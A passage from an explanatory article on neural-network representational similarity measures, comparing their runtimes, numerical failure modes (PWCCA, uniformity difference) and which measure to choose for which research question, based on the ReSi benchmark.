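| RSA | 20 | 8.5 | 13 | 60 | 17 |
| RSM norm difference | 241 | 57 | 83 | 404 | 153 |
| RTD | 15 | 287 | 14 | 29 | 215 |
| IMD | 248 | 164 | 742 | 4,232 | 587 |

These figures are rough because Klabunde and colleagues used different machines and averaged over tests and datasets of different sizes. The averages for ResNets also include the wide inner layers of Test 6, which is probably why CKA is so slow there.

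A few seconds per comparison add up over a whole study. At BERT's average times, comparing all 105 pairs of fifteen models takes about 12 seconds with CKA, three minutes with Jaccard similarity and more than eight hours with RTD. Slow measures also make it harder to find out how much of a score is due to chance. Checking a single score against 1,000 random shuffles of the inputs would take about two minutes with CKA, half an hour with Jaccard similarity and more than three days with RTD.

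Measures that need the full table of similarities between inputs also scale badly, because doubling the number of inputs makes the table four times as large. Linear CKA can instead use the cross-covariance between neurons, which is much smaller than the table if a layer has far fewer neurons than there are inputs.

PWCCA sometimes fails to produce a value, as it did for four of the seven architectures on CIFAR-100 in the accuracy test. PWCCA takes the square roots of a covariance matrix's eigenvalues, and Klabunde and colleagues traced its missing values in the graph domain to negative eigenvalues. A true covariance matrix has none, but rounding errors can push an eigenvalue slightly below zero if some neurons carry almost the same information as others. SVCCA, which discards the lowest-variance directions first, returned a value for all four CIFAR-100 architectures where PWCCA failed.

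Uniformity difference fails less obviously. It sums exp(−2d²) over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself, where d is the distance between the two representations. If the representations of different inputs are all at least five units apart, each term for two different inputs is at most about 10⁻²², too small to affect the sum at normal computer precision. Only the self-pairings then contribute, and they are the same for every network, so every model gets exactly the same uniformity and every pair of models gets a difference of zero. This probably explains why the measure has no valid correlation for four of the seven ImageNet100 architectures. A researcher who looked only at the similarity scores could mistake these zeros for perfect agreement.

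If a measure could not be calculated for a whole group of models, the researchers left it out of that setting, because removing only the group could have made the remaining groups easier to tell apart. The overall ranks are therefore not all based on the same settings. They also don't account for these failures, so a measure that often can't be calculated is less useful in practice than its rank suggests.

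### Choosing a measure

For a first comparison in a familiar domain, it is reasonable to follow ReSi's general advice and use neighbourhood measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard similarity for vision. A researcher with a more specific question can often do better by choosing a measure based on that question.

| Question | Measure to start with | Reason |
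|---|---|---|
| How differently do two seeds of one model predict? | Jaccard for vision, distance correlation for language, RSA for graphs | ReSi's recommendations for tracking output differences |
| Do two networks place the same inputs close together? | Jaccard similarity | Compares nearest neighbours directly |
| Does a high score mean that little is missing? | Orthogonal Procrustes | Gives weaker directions more weight than CKA does |
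| Did training change the overall size of the activations? | Size-and-shape distance or RSM norm difference | Neither removes size |
| Can a linear map predict one network's activations from another's? | Linear regression, in both directions | Tests this directly, and the two directions can differ |
| Do two image models belong to the same family? | RSA or CKA | Separated model families best in the follow-up work to Bo and colleagues |

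A second measure is most useful if it ignores different changes from the first. CKA and distance correlation are closely related, and their JSD correlations differ by at most 0.14 in each of ReSi's six language settings, so agreement between them adds little evidence. CKA and Jaccard similarity make a better pair. If CKA is high and Jaccard similarity is low, the two networks probably share a broad arrangement of the inputs but differ in the details. A high Jaccard similarity with a low CKA suggests that small groups of inputs have stayed together while the groups have moved relative to one another. If two networks are similar under Orthogonal Procrustes but not under the size-and-shape distance, they differ mainly in the size of their activations.

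Raw scores also need a baseline. Comparing several seeds of the same model shows how much similarity to expect when nothing important has changed, and shuffling the inputs shows what score chance alone produces. Researchers should report the exact version of the measure, the preprocessing, the layer and the inputs. They should also explain how they chose the layer, since picking the best of many raises the score.

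For an unfamiliar architecture or type of data, the safest approach is to run a small ReSi-style test first. The researcher trains a few models with and without the difference of interest and checks whether the measure separates the two groups. Five models in each group require only 45 comparisons per measure. Researchers using one of ReSi's 14 architectures can skip the training because the public models already include such groups, and the measures run on ordinary processors.
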